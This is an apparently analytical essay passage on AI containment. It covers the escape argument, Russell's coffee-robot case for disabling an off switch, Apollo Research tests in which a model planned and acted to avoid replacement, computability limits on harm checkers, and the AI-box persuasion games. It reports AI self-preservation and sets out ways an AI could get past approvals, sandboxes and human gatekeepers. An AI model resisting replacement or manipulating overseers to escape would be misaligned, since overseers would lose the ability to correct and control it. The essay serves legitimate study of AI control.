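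Makers have two obvious remedies. They can slow the machine down, perhaps by holding every payment for an hour, though this makes it less useful. Or they can have another machine stop it, which is fast enough but catches only what its designers programmed it to detect. Speed also does little to get a machine past a physical barrier, such as a concrete wall. Wiener's argument is therefore strong only against limits that depend on somebody watching.

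His second argument does rely on intelligence. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", he wrote, and he supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. But a slave who steered his master's decisions was usually still a slave. The slaves also already had wishes of their own, so the example assumes the fourth premise of the escape argument.

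### The comparison with perpetual motion

Yampolskiy compares controlling a superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he accepts that people may do a good job with the next few models, but he says the systems will keep improving and changing themselves, and some people will want to misuse them. People can get a new password after an ordinary security failure, but they would have no second chance after an existential disaster. He argues that they would therefore have to write the most complex software ever without bugs on the first try, and keep it that way for a century or more.

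*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments from interviews on the podcast. It found that Yampolskiy's argument also needs the unstated premise that nobody has ever kept a complex software system free of bugs indefinitely.

That premise seems true, but it only describes past failures. Perpetual motion is impossible because the conservation of energy rules out every design, including those nobody has tried. The comparison would be exact only if a similar law ruled out every way of keeping an AI safe, and computability theory is the most likely place to find one. In another interview, with Info-Tech Research Group, Yampolskiy forecast that the chances of success were "close to zero", which is short of calling it impossible.

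Requiring zero bugs is also stricter than containment needs, since most bugs in a program don't let anything out. What matters is the risk of escape in each year. If it is *p*₁ in the first year, *p*₂ in the second, and so on, then

chance of never escaping = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

If a system has a constant 1% risk of escaping each year, it has a 37% chance of staying contained for a century, and that chance approaches zero over time. A smaller constant risk only delays this. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance that the system never escapes is about 98%. A system can therefore carry some risk every year and still be likely to stay contained permanently, as long as the risk shrinks fast enough that the yearly figures add up to a small total.

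LeCun expects countermeasures to keep up with AI, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy expects them to fall behind, because he thinks the gap between people and machines will eventually become too large. Koçak and colleagues found that both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree on what current systems can do. They differ over how fast new abilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures.

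Yampolskiy's more formal work is also less absolute than the slogan. In a 2022 paper, he wrote that some types of control may be possible in certain situations, but that partial control is probably not enough in most cases.

### Limiting authority instead of intelligence

Another answer to the escape argument accepts that systems may become far more intelligent than people and denies that this is the main danger. Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, proposes that a system's effect on the world depends on its intelligence *I*, its relevant knowledge *K* and its control *C*. By control he means the set of actions that its permissions, tools and physical access allow. He gives each a score from 0 to 1 and combines them like this:

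competence = *IKC* + *KC* + *C*

The first term represents new discoveries that the system makes and uses. The second represents following known procedures, which takes little intelligence. The third represents authority that requires neither new discoveries nor known procedures. For instance, a person of ordinary ability who inherits a dictatorship can do enormous harm.

We can rewrite the formula as *C*(*IK* + *K* + 1). A system with no control has no effect, however intelligent it is, and halving its control halves its effect. Reducing its intelligence from the maximum to zero removes at most a third of its effect. These results follow from the form of the formula, which Luuk offers as a minimal scheme, so they aren't evidence that control matters more than intelligence.

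The equation also treats control as given, but according to the escape argument, an intelligent system can increase its own control by finding an opening. Luuk discusses this objection under the name "Universal Exploitability Premise", the claim that every sufficiently complex system has a flaw that leads to critical authority and that a superintelligence will find it. He concedes that if this premise is true, restricting control is ultimately futile and people can rely only on giving the system the right aims.

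But he denies that it follows from superintelligence. To get past a boundary quickly, a system has to find a flaw, obtain the information and permitted actions it needs to exploit it, and act before anyone responds. Whether it can do each of these depends on how people built that boundary. This seems to be the best reply to the escape argument, because it replaces a claim about every boundary with several claims that engineers can investigate for one boundary at a time.

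Luuk also simulated agents searching through ideas, many of them worthless. An agent picks the best idea available with probability β, which stands for its intelligence, and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the ideas are useful, its chance of picking a useful one is

β + (1 − β)*r*

When one idea in a hundred is useful, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds about 90% of the time and an agent with β = 0.1 about 11%, so the first is roughly eight times as fast. It can never be more than nine times as fast, however rare useful ideas become. We can learn little about real minds from this limit, because it depends on the weaker agent's β. If that were 0.001, the limit would be 900 times.

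The simulation's findings about delay are more useful. When Luuk added ten points in a digital setting where an agent had to wait for authorisation, the more intelligent agent's advantage fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The advantage shrinks because both agents wait equally long. If a job takes one agent 10 hours and another 80, the first is eight times as fast. If both must also wait 60 hours for approvals, the totals are 70 and 140 hours, and the first is only twice as fast.

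This also gives people the time that Wiener thought they would lack. The system must not be able to bypass the approvals, which is why Luuk recommends separate approvers, hardware keys and other physical steps. He acknowledges that commercial pressure works against these safeguards, since companies want agents with broad permissions and few delays.

Luuk's argument that progress has to be slow is weakest for software sandboxes, the setting where escape is most often at issue. A laboratory experiment may take months however intelligent the experimenter is, but a program may be able to test thousands of ideas about a sandbox in a minute. Luuk accepts that purely digital settings are an exception.

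### Whether the system would have a reason

In 2019 several prominent researchers argued about the fourth premise in a public online discussion, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that systems with very different final goals will adopt some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, because these help achieve almost any final goal.

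Stuart Russell's example was a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. Suppose it gets 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and a person will switch it off first with probability *p*. If it leaves the person alone, it can expect 1 − *p*. If it can disable the person without losing any reward, it can expect 1. The best plan is therefore to disable the person, however small *p* is, even though nobody gave the robot an instinct for survival.

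LeCun answered that only "unbelievably stupid" designers would leave out a safeguard. In the calculation, a safeguard is a penalty *c* for disabling the person. The robot then gains from disabling the person only if *c* is less than *p*, so a large enough penalty removes the incentive.

A penalty for disabling people would not stop a robot from preventing its shutdown in some other way, so the penalty has to cover every action with that effect. The neuroscientist Tony Zador, who was on LeCun's side, suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell pointed out that people wanted to prevent this too.

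LeCun also replied that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is true, but it doesn't help with goals that never end. He added that makers can correct a bad objective when they notice it, and gave the example of Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks. Russell took this as proof that people do give powerful systems the wrong objective. Both were right about Facebook, which had chosen a bad objective and was still able to change it.

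LeCun also argued that a virus can kill a far more intelligent host, which is as good a counterexample to Rudnick's general principle as the fungus. He went too far in claiming that specialised machines always beat general ones, so that a defensive AI with similar computing power would win. AlphaZero used one general learning method, trained separately for each game, and beat champion programs at both chess and Go.

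His more basic point was that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". Orangutans are intelligent but show little interest in dominating one another, which he attributed to their not being social. He thought intermediate goals influence behaviour much less than built-in drives do. This is a good answer to people who expect an AI to want power for its own sake. But the escape argument doesn't require such a drive, because an agent has a reason to cross a boundary whenever its task is easier to finish on the other side.

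*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues against one part of the theory, the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. It is irrational for an agent not to take the means to a goal it has, but an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it. If this is correct, rationality alone won't make a system protect its goals from change. But the coffee robot still has its goal when it decides what to do about the off switch, so the objection doesn't affect Russell's example.

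Tests by Apollo Research now provide some experimental evidence. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, described them in a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*. A model given a task came across information that a new version would replace it, made plans to avoid this, and acted on them. Its developers had not deliberately given it a drive to survive. The result fits Russell's account, since a replaced model can't finish its task, but the model might also have been following a pattern from the many stories people have written about machines in that situation.

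The two sides still largely disagree. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports Bengio's warning about machines with their own "preservation goals" within ten years. LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun blames leaky sandboxes for the recent cases of rogue agents. His account supports the first premise, at least for those sandboxes. It explains how the agents could get out, but not why they took the steps that led outside.

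LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction in Seoul on 12 October 2026. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports his argument that current AI isn't clever enough to control humanity and that progress is too gradual for an all-powerful system to appear suddenly. He added that with proper standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He had mentioned in the 2019 discussion that early jetliners lost wings. Engineers made later aircraft safer by studying such accidents, so the comparison holds only if AI control failures stay small enough for people to learn from them, and Yampolskiy doubts that they will.

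## What computability theory proves about containment

Yampolskiy's comparison with perpetual motion would need a law that rules out every way of containing an AI. In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca, a computer scientist at the Autonomous University of Madrid, and five co-authors published what looks like such a law in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They proved a theorem about programs that do harm and concluded that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. The theorem is correct, but the conclusion needs further assumptions, which are much easier to doubt.

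### The halting problem

The *halting problem* is to find a single procedure that correctly determines, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists.

Running a program isn't enough to show that it will never stop, because one that is still going after a year might stop tomorrow. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. A program that tests each of these even numbers in turn and stops if it finds an exception will stop only if the conjecture is false. When Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026, nobody had proved or disproved the conjecture, and nobody had found an exception below 4 × 10¹⁸.

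The usual proof that the halting problem has no solution is short:

1. Suppose a procedure *H* always answers correctly whether a given program stops on a given input.
2. Write a program *G* that takes the text of any program and asks *H* whether that program stops when its input is its own text.
3. If *H* answers yes, *G* goes into an endless loop. If *H* answers no, *G* stops.
4. Now run *G* on its own text. If *H* answers that *G* stops, *G* loops forever, and if *H* answers that it doesn't, *G* stops.

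*H* is wrong either way, so no such procedure can exist. This natural limit applies to a superintelligence running on a computer as much as to the people who built it.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would also solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a procedure called Harm always finishes, and answers correctly whether running any given program on any given input will harm people.
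2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if *T* finishes, does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm harms people if *T* stops on *I*, and otherwise it doesn't.
4. So anyone who wants to know whether *T* stops on *I* can ask Harm about HaltHarm, without ever running it.
5. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

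No single procedure can correctly answer, for every program and input, whether the program will do something forbidden. A procedure can still be useful even if it is sometimes wrong or sometimes declines to answer. Pérez-Acle also points out that a long enough simulation will reveal a forbidden action if the program takes one, but no amount of simulation can show that a program never will.

The theorem doesn't identify any particular program whose safety we can never know. Suppose a program does harm only if its search finds a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Anyone can now show that this program is harmless, but nobody could have done so before Andrew Wiles published a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1995.

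### The step to superintelligence

To get from programs in general to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it must be able to simulate any program on any input, and that it can do at least one harmful thing. The full argument is roughly:

1. No procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program does harm.
2. A superintelligence can simulate every program on every input.
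3. So no procedure can decide, for every situation, whether the superintelligence will do harm.
4. Containing it requires such a procedure.
5. So nobody can contain it.

The third step requires more than the ability to simulate every program. Some of Pérez-Acle's own proofs use simulators that run a copy of another program without letting its actions affect anything outside. Such a simulator could run any program and still be harmless, because it could run HaltHarm and skip the harmful instruction. For the argument to work, the superintelligence would have to carry out any program's instructions in the outside world, which would be strange behavior for an intelligent system.

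The fourth step depends on an unusual definition. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". By that definition, a computer locked in a vault is not contained, because the vault also blocks harmless actions. Their wording later became more careful. The preprint's abstract called "such containment" impossible (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*), and the published version changed this to "total containment".

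The proof also doesn't depend on the program being intelligent. HaltHarm can be a few lines long, and the theorem applies to word processors as much as to superintelligences. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't lead to a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, partly because learning systems are harder to predict. They may well be right, but that is a claim about learning systems and doesn't follow from the theorem.

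### The reply from Cambridge

The published paper attracted a lot of press coverage. The Max Planck Society said in *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that controlling a superintelligent AI would be "fundamentally impossible". The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) responded on 25 February 2021.

CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) traces the core of the proof to Henry Gordon Rice, who showed in 1953 that no general procedure can identify which programs behave in a given way. But engineers want to know about particular programs, and some of those are entirely predictable, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER adds that makers could build an AI that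 doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want it to solve aren't arbitrary.

CSER does not claim that advanced AI will be predictable in practice. Complex programs can have unintended consequences, and CSER considers these a great potential source of risk.

CSER is less convincing when it suggests that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss *busy beavers*, very simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine with only five internal states that stops after 47,176,870 steps. More than thirty years later, about 40 other five-state machines, none of them designed to be difficult, seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked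 proof, which supports CSER's broader point that people can often work out what a particular program does.

Alfonseca and his co-authors seem not to have published a direct reply. A month earlier, however, Alfonseca had given a narrower version of the conclusion in Synced's *Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?* (2021), saying that a superintelligence "can be controlled in some cases, but not all". This is much closer to what the theorem supports. In Motherboard (2016), he had considered the suggestion that people might make an AI behave properly from the start. He believed it would not be feasible to make sure that a superintelligence never caused harm, but this was an opinion about engineering that he hadn't derived from the proof.

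The 2021 paper partly answers CSER. It argues that existing methods of proving programs correct work only for highly restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling, while a superintelligence would use a general programming language and take the state of the world as its input. But CSER's one-line program could be written in the same language, so the language is not the problem. The variety of inputs is a serious practical difficulty, but the theorem doesn't show that it is insurmountable.

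### Boundaries that don't predict anything

Alfonseca and colleagues' control procedure has to decide whether a program is harmful before allowing it to run. Many real boundaries don't require that decision. An operating system can let a program run and refuse a forbidden action when the program attempts it. It would contain HaltHarm by blocking the harmful instruction if the program ever reached it, and nobody would need to know whether *T* stops.

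An operating system can block a harmful action without predicting whether a program will attempt it. This contains the program only if the system recognises the action and the program has no other way to cause the same effect. Makers can get either condition wrong, but computability theory doesn't imply that they must.

### Computers with finite memory

Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with *m* bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ different states. If it receives nothing from outside, its current state determines the next one. So if it is still running after 2ᵐ steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. In principle, then, somebody could run any program on that computer for 2ᵐ steps and find out whether it ever does harm.

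Checking a finite computer by going through its possible states rarely helps in practice. Just 300 bits have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a phone has billions of bits. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) adds that this check takes a much bigger computer, which would itself need checking by an even bigger one.

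Setting a time limit makes the problem solvable, but not always quickly. Pérez-Acle describes a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes well before the time limit, the program has time to do this, and the prediction is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore sometimes take about as long as running the program.

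Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short random programs, and 1.6% of them did the forbidden thing. Running each program for 128 steps caught every violation among the programs whose behaviour he could establish. This result is reassuring about accidental violations, but less so about a system that is looking for a way past the checker.

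Melo and colleagues apply the same ideas to neural networks. A standard network does a fixed amount of calculation for each output, so it always finishes. If developers put the network in a loop, as they do in an agent, it could run forever unless they cap the number of steps. Developers can then add a "judge" program that replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless default. This guarantees that every output passes the judge's test, but Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the hard part is writing a judge that captures what people want.

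### A cautious checker

Makers can also use a checker that refuses everything it can't prove safe. Suppose programs in a small language do arithmetic and return a number. The checker accepts a program only if it meets three conditions:

1. Every loop has the form "repeat *k* times", where *k* is a number that appears in the program.
2. The program has no other way of going back to an earlier instruction.
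3. It contains no outside calls, meaning instructions that send a message, change a file or start another program.

The checker only has to read the program's text, so it always finishes. Every program it accepts also finishes. For example, a program with three nested loops of 1,000 repetitions each carries out the innermost instructions exactly a billion times. An accepted program can affect things outside it only through the number it returns, because it has no instructions for doing so any other way.

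| Program | Verdict | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Add the numbers from 1 to 1,000 | Accept | Return 500,500 |
| HaltHarm | Refuse | Harm people if *T* stops |
| Delete every file if 1 = 2 | Refuse | Nothing |
| Keep dividing until the remainder is 0 | Refuse | Find the largest number that divides two others |

The last two programs are harmless, but a cautious checker refuses them anyway. Sometimes a programmer can rewrite such a program so that the checker accepts it. The program in the last row is Euclid's algorithm, which always stops. For numbers of up to 20 digits it never needs more than 100 divisions, so the programmer can write "repeat 100 times" and have the program do nothing once the remainder reaches 0. The checker will accept this version, which gives the same answers.

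Other losses are permanent. One example is a program that takes the text of any accepted program, works out what that program would return when given its own text, and adds one. It is harmless and always finishes, but the checker can't accept any version of it, because an accepted version, when given its own text, would have to return one more than it returns.

Pérez-Acle proves that every such checker refuses some harmless programs, and measures how many in some very small cases. He tested a crude checker that refuses any program containing the forbidden instruction, even if the program never reaches it. It accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. More sophisticated checkers can do better, and some are in everyday use. One, eBPF, admits extensions to the core of an operating system only if it can prove them safe.

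The ban on outside calls limits an AI agent's usefulness more than the other rules do, so its makers would have to allow some calls and restrict them in other ways. They could still run a checker on the programs an AI writes, which is the case Pérez-Acle has in mind, without proving anything about the AI itself.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that people can verify a single, fixed, finite system, at least in principle, but argues that the guarantee may no longer hold once the system starts modifying itself. No algorithm can determine, for every system, whether its next change will keep it safe. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

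That conclusion seems too strong, because makers could require a checker to prove each new version safe before it runs. The system could then keep changing, but it would have to forgo some harmless improvements that the checker couldn't prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita fairly regards such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality. Nobody knows how large the sacrifice would be for a modern AI, since no existing checker can prove much about how a large trained model will behave.

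## Why it matters who thought of the escape route

When nobody can prove that a boundary will hold, people often judge it by whether anyone can think of a way past it. What they learn depends on who has tried. If a security researcher has found a route, a system with at least the researcher's abilities could presumably take it. If nobody has found one, either the boundary is good or the people examining it have missed a route.

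### Routes that people have already found

The argument from human examples is short:

1. A person, starting from a certain position, got past a certain boundary.
2. A system starts from the same position, faces the same boundary and can do everything the person did.
3. So the system could get past it too.

If a graduate student has published and demonstrated an escape route, we know the route exists, whereas a route that only a superintelligence could think of is speculation. The demonstrated route sets a lower bound on what the system can do, and we need no theory of superintelligence to establish it.

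The second premise needs scrutiny because researchers demonstrating an attack usually have equipment outside the boundary, can try as often as they like, and face nobody who wants to stop them. For example, the researchers who got data out of a computer with no network connection needed a receiver nearby, which a system in an empty vault would not have.

We also can't tell from a lower bound how much more the system could do. If a child can climb a fence, an adult probably can too, but that doesn't show whether the adult could climb the wall behind it.

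A system that follows a published escape route has shown that it can carry out the steps, but its makers could have read the same paper and closed that route first. A system that works out a new route is more worrying because it has shown that it can search for routes its makers could not have read about.

### Yudkowsky's quiz show

Yudkowsky makes the lower-bound argument through a quiz show in a dialogue he published in 2026 and drafted two years earlier. The host asks whether a superintelligence could do various things that sound impossible. One contestant, Soberskeptic, usually says no, while his rival Oldhand, who knows computer security, usually says yes. The host always sides with Oldhand.

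One question is whether a superintelligence could learn a device's secret encryption key by filming the device from outside. Soberskeptic finds this absurd, and even Oldhand gives it only a 10% chance for a randomly chosen device. The host replies that human researchers have already done it with a commercial phone, by a method that surprises Oldhand. People had also already published the attacks relevant to the questions about the computer without network hardware and the program with a safety proof.

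Another question is how small a solar-powered factory could be and still build a complete copy of itself from raw materials. Soberskeptic guesses that it would be ten metres across and take a week to copy itself. But a tree is such a factory, and Oldhand adds that some algae cells are little more than a thousandth of a millimetre across and copy themselves in about six hours. Natural selection produced that design without any intelligence.

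Oldhand says no once, to travelling much faster than light. Without that answer, readers could mistake the dialogue for a claim that a superintelligence can do anything.

Oldhand acknowledges that all the examples except the one about light concern "what clever humans have already figured out" or what evolution has done. He says a superintelligence would be "a qualitatively different story". He wants people to stop concluding that something is impossible because they can't immediately see how to do it.

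The examples support that advice. They give much less support to the "qualitatively different story", because we can't infer from a lower bound how far above it a superintelligence would be. Yudkowsky also chose questions whose surprising answers he already knew. Somebody could write an equally long quiz about attacks that failed. To find out how often "impossible" just means "I can't see how", we would need to list things that experts call impossible today, wait some years, and count how many anyone has managed.

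The last question is how much a superintelligence could influence a person by talking. Soberskeptic admits that con artists and prophets are persuasive, but says there is "no evidence that any mind can be better".

There is now some evidence that AI can out-persuade human experts, at least in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. The AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters on a 100-point scale of agreement. None of the 275 individual persuaders in the paper's first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

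But the AI's advantage seems to come from writing more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Makers could impose the same limits on a system that talks to a gatekeeper, though it might still be as persuasive as a champion debater. Getting a gatekeeper to break a rule is also much harder than shifting someone's view of a policy by a few points.

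Soberskeptic finally argues that people are stubborn and can decide in advance to refuse. Oldhand answers that a superintelligence might want him to believe this, because a man who thinks he can't be persuaded will keep talking without taking precautions. That is a good reason not to rely on a guard's resolve, but it isn't an objection to forbidding the guard to talk to the system at all. Soberskeptic then agrees that somebody should test the matter with a human playing the AI, and realises while saying so that this has already been done.

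### The AI-box experiment

Yudkowsky devised the test in 2002 to settle an argument. People kept telling him that a dangerous AI would be safe in sealed hardware with a single text channel to its programmers. He replied that an AI far more intelligent than a human would persuade someone to let it out, and they answered that they could just say no.

One player acts as the AI and the other as the gatekeeper. They talk in a private text chat for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper hasn't let the AI out by then, the AI player pays a small sum. Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and against David McFadzean that July for $20. Both gatekeepers let him out.

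He wrote down the full rules only after those games:

- The AI player may lie and may promise anything within the story, but can't offer real money or make real threats.
- The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking him into typing the words doesn't count.
- The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including stepping out of character, but has to keep talking and can't consult friends.
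- The AI player decides the result of any test within the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and it works.
- Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky says he followed the rules for the AI player in the first two games as well. His policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing an AI and said they could not imagine being persuaded.

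Accounts of the results differ, mostly because they stop at different points. Yudkowsky (2002), in *AI-Box Experiments*, lists only the two games he had played by then, both of which he won. He later played three more for much larger stakes, after people offered him up to $5,000 if he could persuade them. He won the first of these and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked what losing did to him. His total was three wins in five games, the figure Slashdot repeats from the *Guardian*. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) mentions his success and replications by other people, but not the losses.

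Some of those other people played more often. LessWrong's *AI Boxing* records 26 games by Justin Corwin, who found his own subjects, set no time limit, and won many but not all of the games. After one win, a player known as Tuxedage accepted the two highest bids for a rematch to find out whether the win had been luck. He lost both games, one of which lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words. Tuxedage reports two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* and doubts that any easy trigger works on everyone, but thinks a difficult one might exist for each person.

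Critics complain that nobody can assess Yudkowsky's wins without the transcripts. The gatekeepers may have faced an argument they couldn't answer, grown tired, or cared more about an interesting evening than about $10. Some critics suspect a bribe or a private arrangement. His two losses are evidence against this, because a player who could fix the results would be unlikely to lose the games with the most money at stake on purpose.

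The gatekeeper who let Yudkowsky out in the third game later said that he had tried to be indifferent to the money and mainly wanted to see how Yudkowsky did it. He doubts Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win, and he still favours boxing AI systems. If he is right, the games are weak evidence of how a guard would act if he would lose his job for letting an AI out.

Yudkowsky keeps the transcripts secret because he thinks anyone who read one would say "I wouldn't have been convinced by that" and go on believing that nothing else could convince them either. He is probably right that readers would react this way, but some of them would be right about themselves, and secrecy prevents us from finding out which ones. It also stops AI makers from training guards to resist whatever he did. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) describes the games as informal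 studies that provide data about the strategies an AI would use. Yudkowsky's games provide hardly any such data, since he has disclosed only that he used no special trick and "did it the hard way". The LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing*, however, lists one game between two other players whose log was published.

The experiments could have produced better evidence and still kept the secret. An independent referee could have read the transcripts and confirmed that the players followed the rules. Hal Finney, an early reader of the rules, suggested letting the public question each gatekeeper beforehand, so that everyone could see how firm he was.

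Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if his five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three wins in five would be compatible with a true success rate between about 15% and 95%. But he didn't need a rate for his original purpose, because one honest win is enough to refute his opponents' claim that a person who has resolved to say no will say no.

It is hard to judge whether a real AI would find escape easier or harder. In the game, a human plays the AI, has only a couple of hours, and can't win by trickery, whereas a real guard might open a boundary by accident. But a real guard could end the conversation or ask a colleague, and would have far more than $20 to lose. He might also have far more to gain, if he came to believe the system could cure his child.

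### The sceptic's dilemma

People who doubt that an AI would escape can turn the question of authorship against those who expect it:

1. Either you can describe the route the system would take, or you can't.
2. If you can describe it, the makers can close it.
3. If you can't describe it, you have no evidence that it exists.
4. So you have given us no reason to expect an escape.

The second step is only partly true. Makers who know about a route can't always close it easily, because it may depend on hardware they have already bought or a permission the system needs for its work. Closing one route also doesn't show that there are no others.

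Makers can estimate how many openings they haven't found. Suppose two teams search the same boundary separately. One finds 20 openings and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's openings, so it probably found about half of all the openings. That means there should be about 30 in total. Together the teams have found 25, which leaves about five.

This method assumes that the teams search independently and that every opening is equally easy to find. If both teams trained at the same place and overlook the same things, their lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low. In the worst case, they produce identical lists, and the estimated number of undiscovered openings is zero.

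The third step reflects a reasonable suspicion of claims that nobody can test. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the opposing view in an essay read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025). In his example, a chimp in a tree might feel safe from humans because it could never predict ladders, chainsaws or helicopters.

The image is persuasive partly because we already know about helicopters. A chimp who reasoned that cleverer animals can always find a way would have been right about the tree, but he would have been just as confident that they could reach him instantly from another galaxy. So we can't infer which barriers will be overcome from the chimp's ignorance of helicopters alone. A better answer to the third step has to explain how we could have evidence of a result without knowing how it would be reached.

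### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what he believes when he believes that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is a very strong player. He can't predict Kasparov's next move. If he tried, he would guess whatever move looked best to him, and he would do the same for an ordinary grandmaster. But he expects Kasparov to win. A passage quoted in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* describes this as predicting the result "without being able to predict any of the intermediate steps".

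A weaker player can't predict a stronger player's moves, because anyone who could would play just as well by copying them. This was true of Samuel and his checkers program, and Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the same reasoning to Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. So a sceptic who asks people to describe how a far more capable system would escape is asking for something they could provide only if they were equally capable.

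One reader objected that coins behave in the same way. Nobody can predict a single toss, but 1,000 tosses will almost certainly give between 450 and 550 heads, and coins aren't intelligent. This is correct, and we can be confident about the total because we know the probability of each toss and can add them up. We don't know the probabilities of Kasparov's moves, and a comment on *Belief in Intelligence* points out that even those would not be enough, because we also need to know that he is trying to win. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, Deep Blue's programmers knew that their machine was trying to win, although they could not foresee its moves.

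We also need a track record. People expected Kasparov to win because he had beaten strong players for years. The starting position also has to be winnable. A player with only a king left can at best draw, however brilliant he is, because a king alone can't give checkmate.

The result depends on the size of the handicap when the engine starts with more than a lone king but less than a full set of pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal put his own chance of beating the engine Stockfish in a fair game at one in 1.3 million, and tried to find out how many pieces it would have to give up before he could win. Stockfish was not designed to play from so far behind, but Leela Chess Zero's volunteers have since developed versions of their engine for that purpose.

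| Leela's handicap | Time for each player | Opponents | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 75% of 59 games |
| A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players with an average rating of about 2,170 | 71% of 31 games |
| A queen for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 41% of 34 games |

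The figures come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), and count a draw as half a win. Xiong was the only player to finish ahead in the queen-for-knight challenge, which several other grandmasters tried.

With a rook missing, Leela's results were about 600 rating points better in the fast games than in the slow ones. The extra time helped the humans, and Leela moved quickly even in the slow games. Everyone who beat it in the slow games had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by another engine, while some who scored above 90% lost.

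Chess ratings turn this into a forecast. If one player's rating exceeds another's by *d* points, the stronger player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the Leela matches, estimates that in slow games the engine without a rook is an even match for a player rated about 2,400. It should therefore score about 91% against a player rated 2,000 and only about 9% against one rated 2,800. Without predicting a single move, we could predict that the engine would beat the weaker player and lose to the stronger one with the same handicap.

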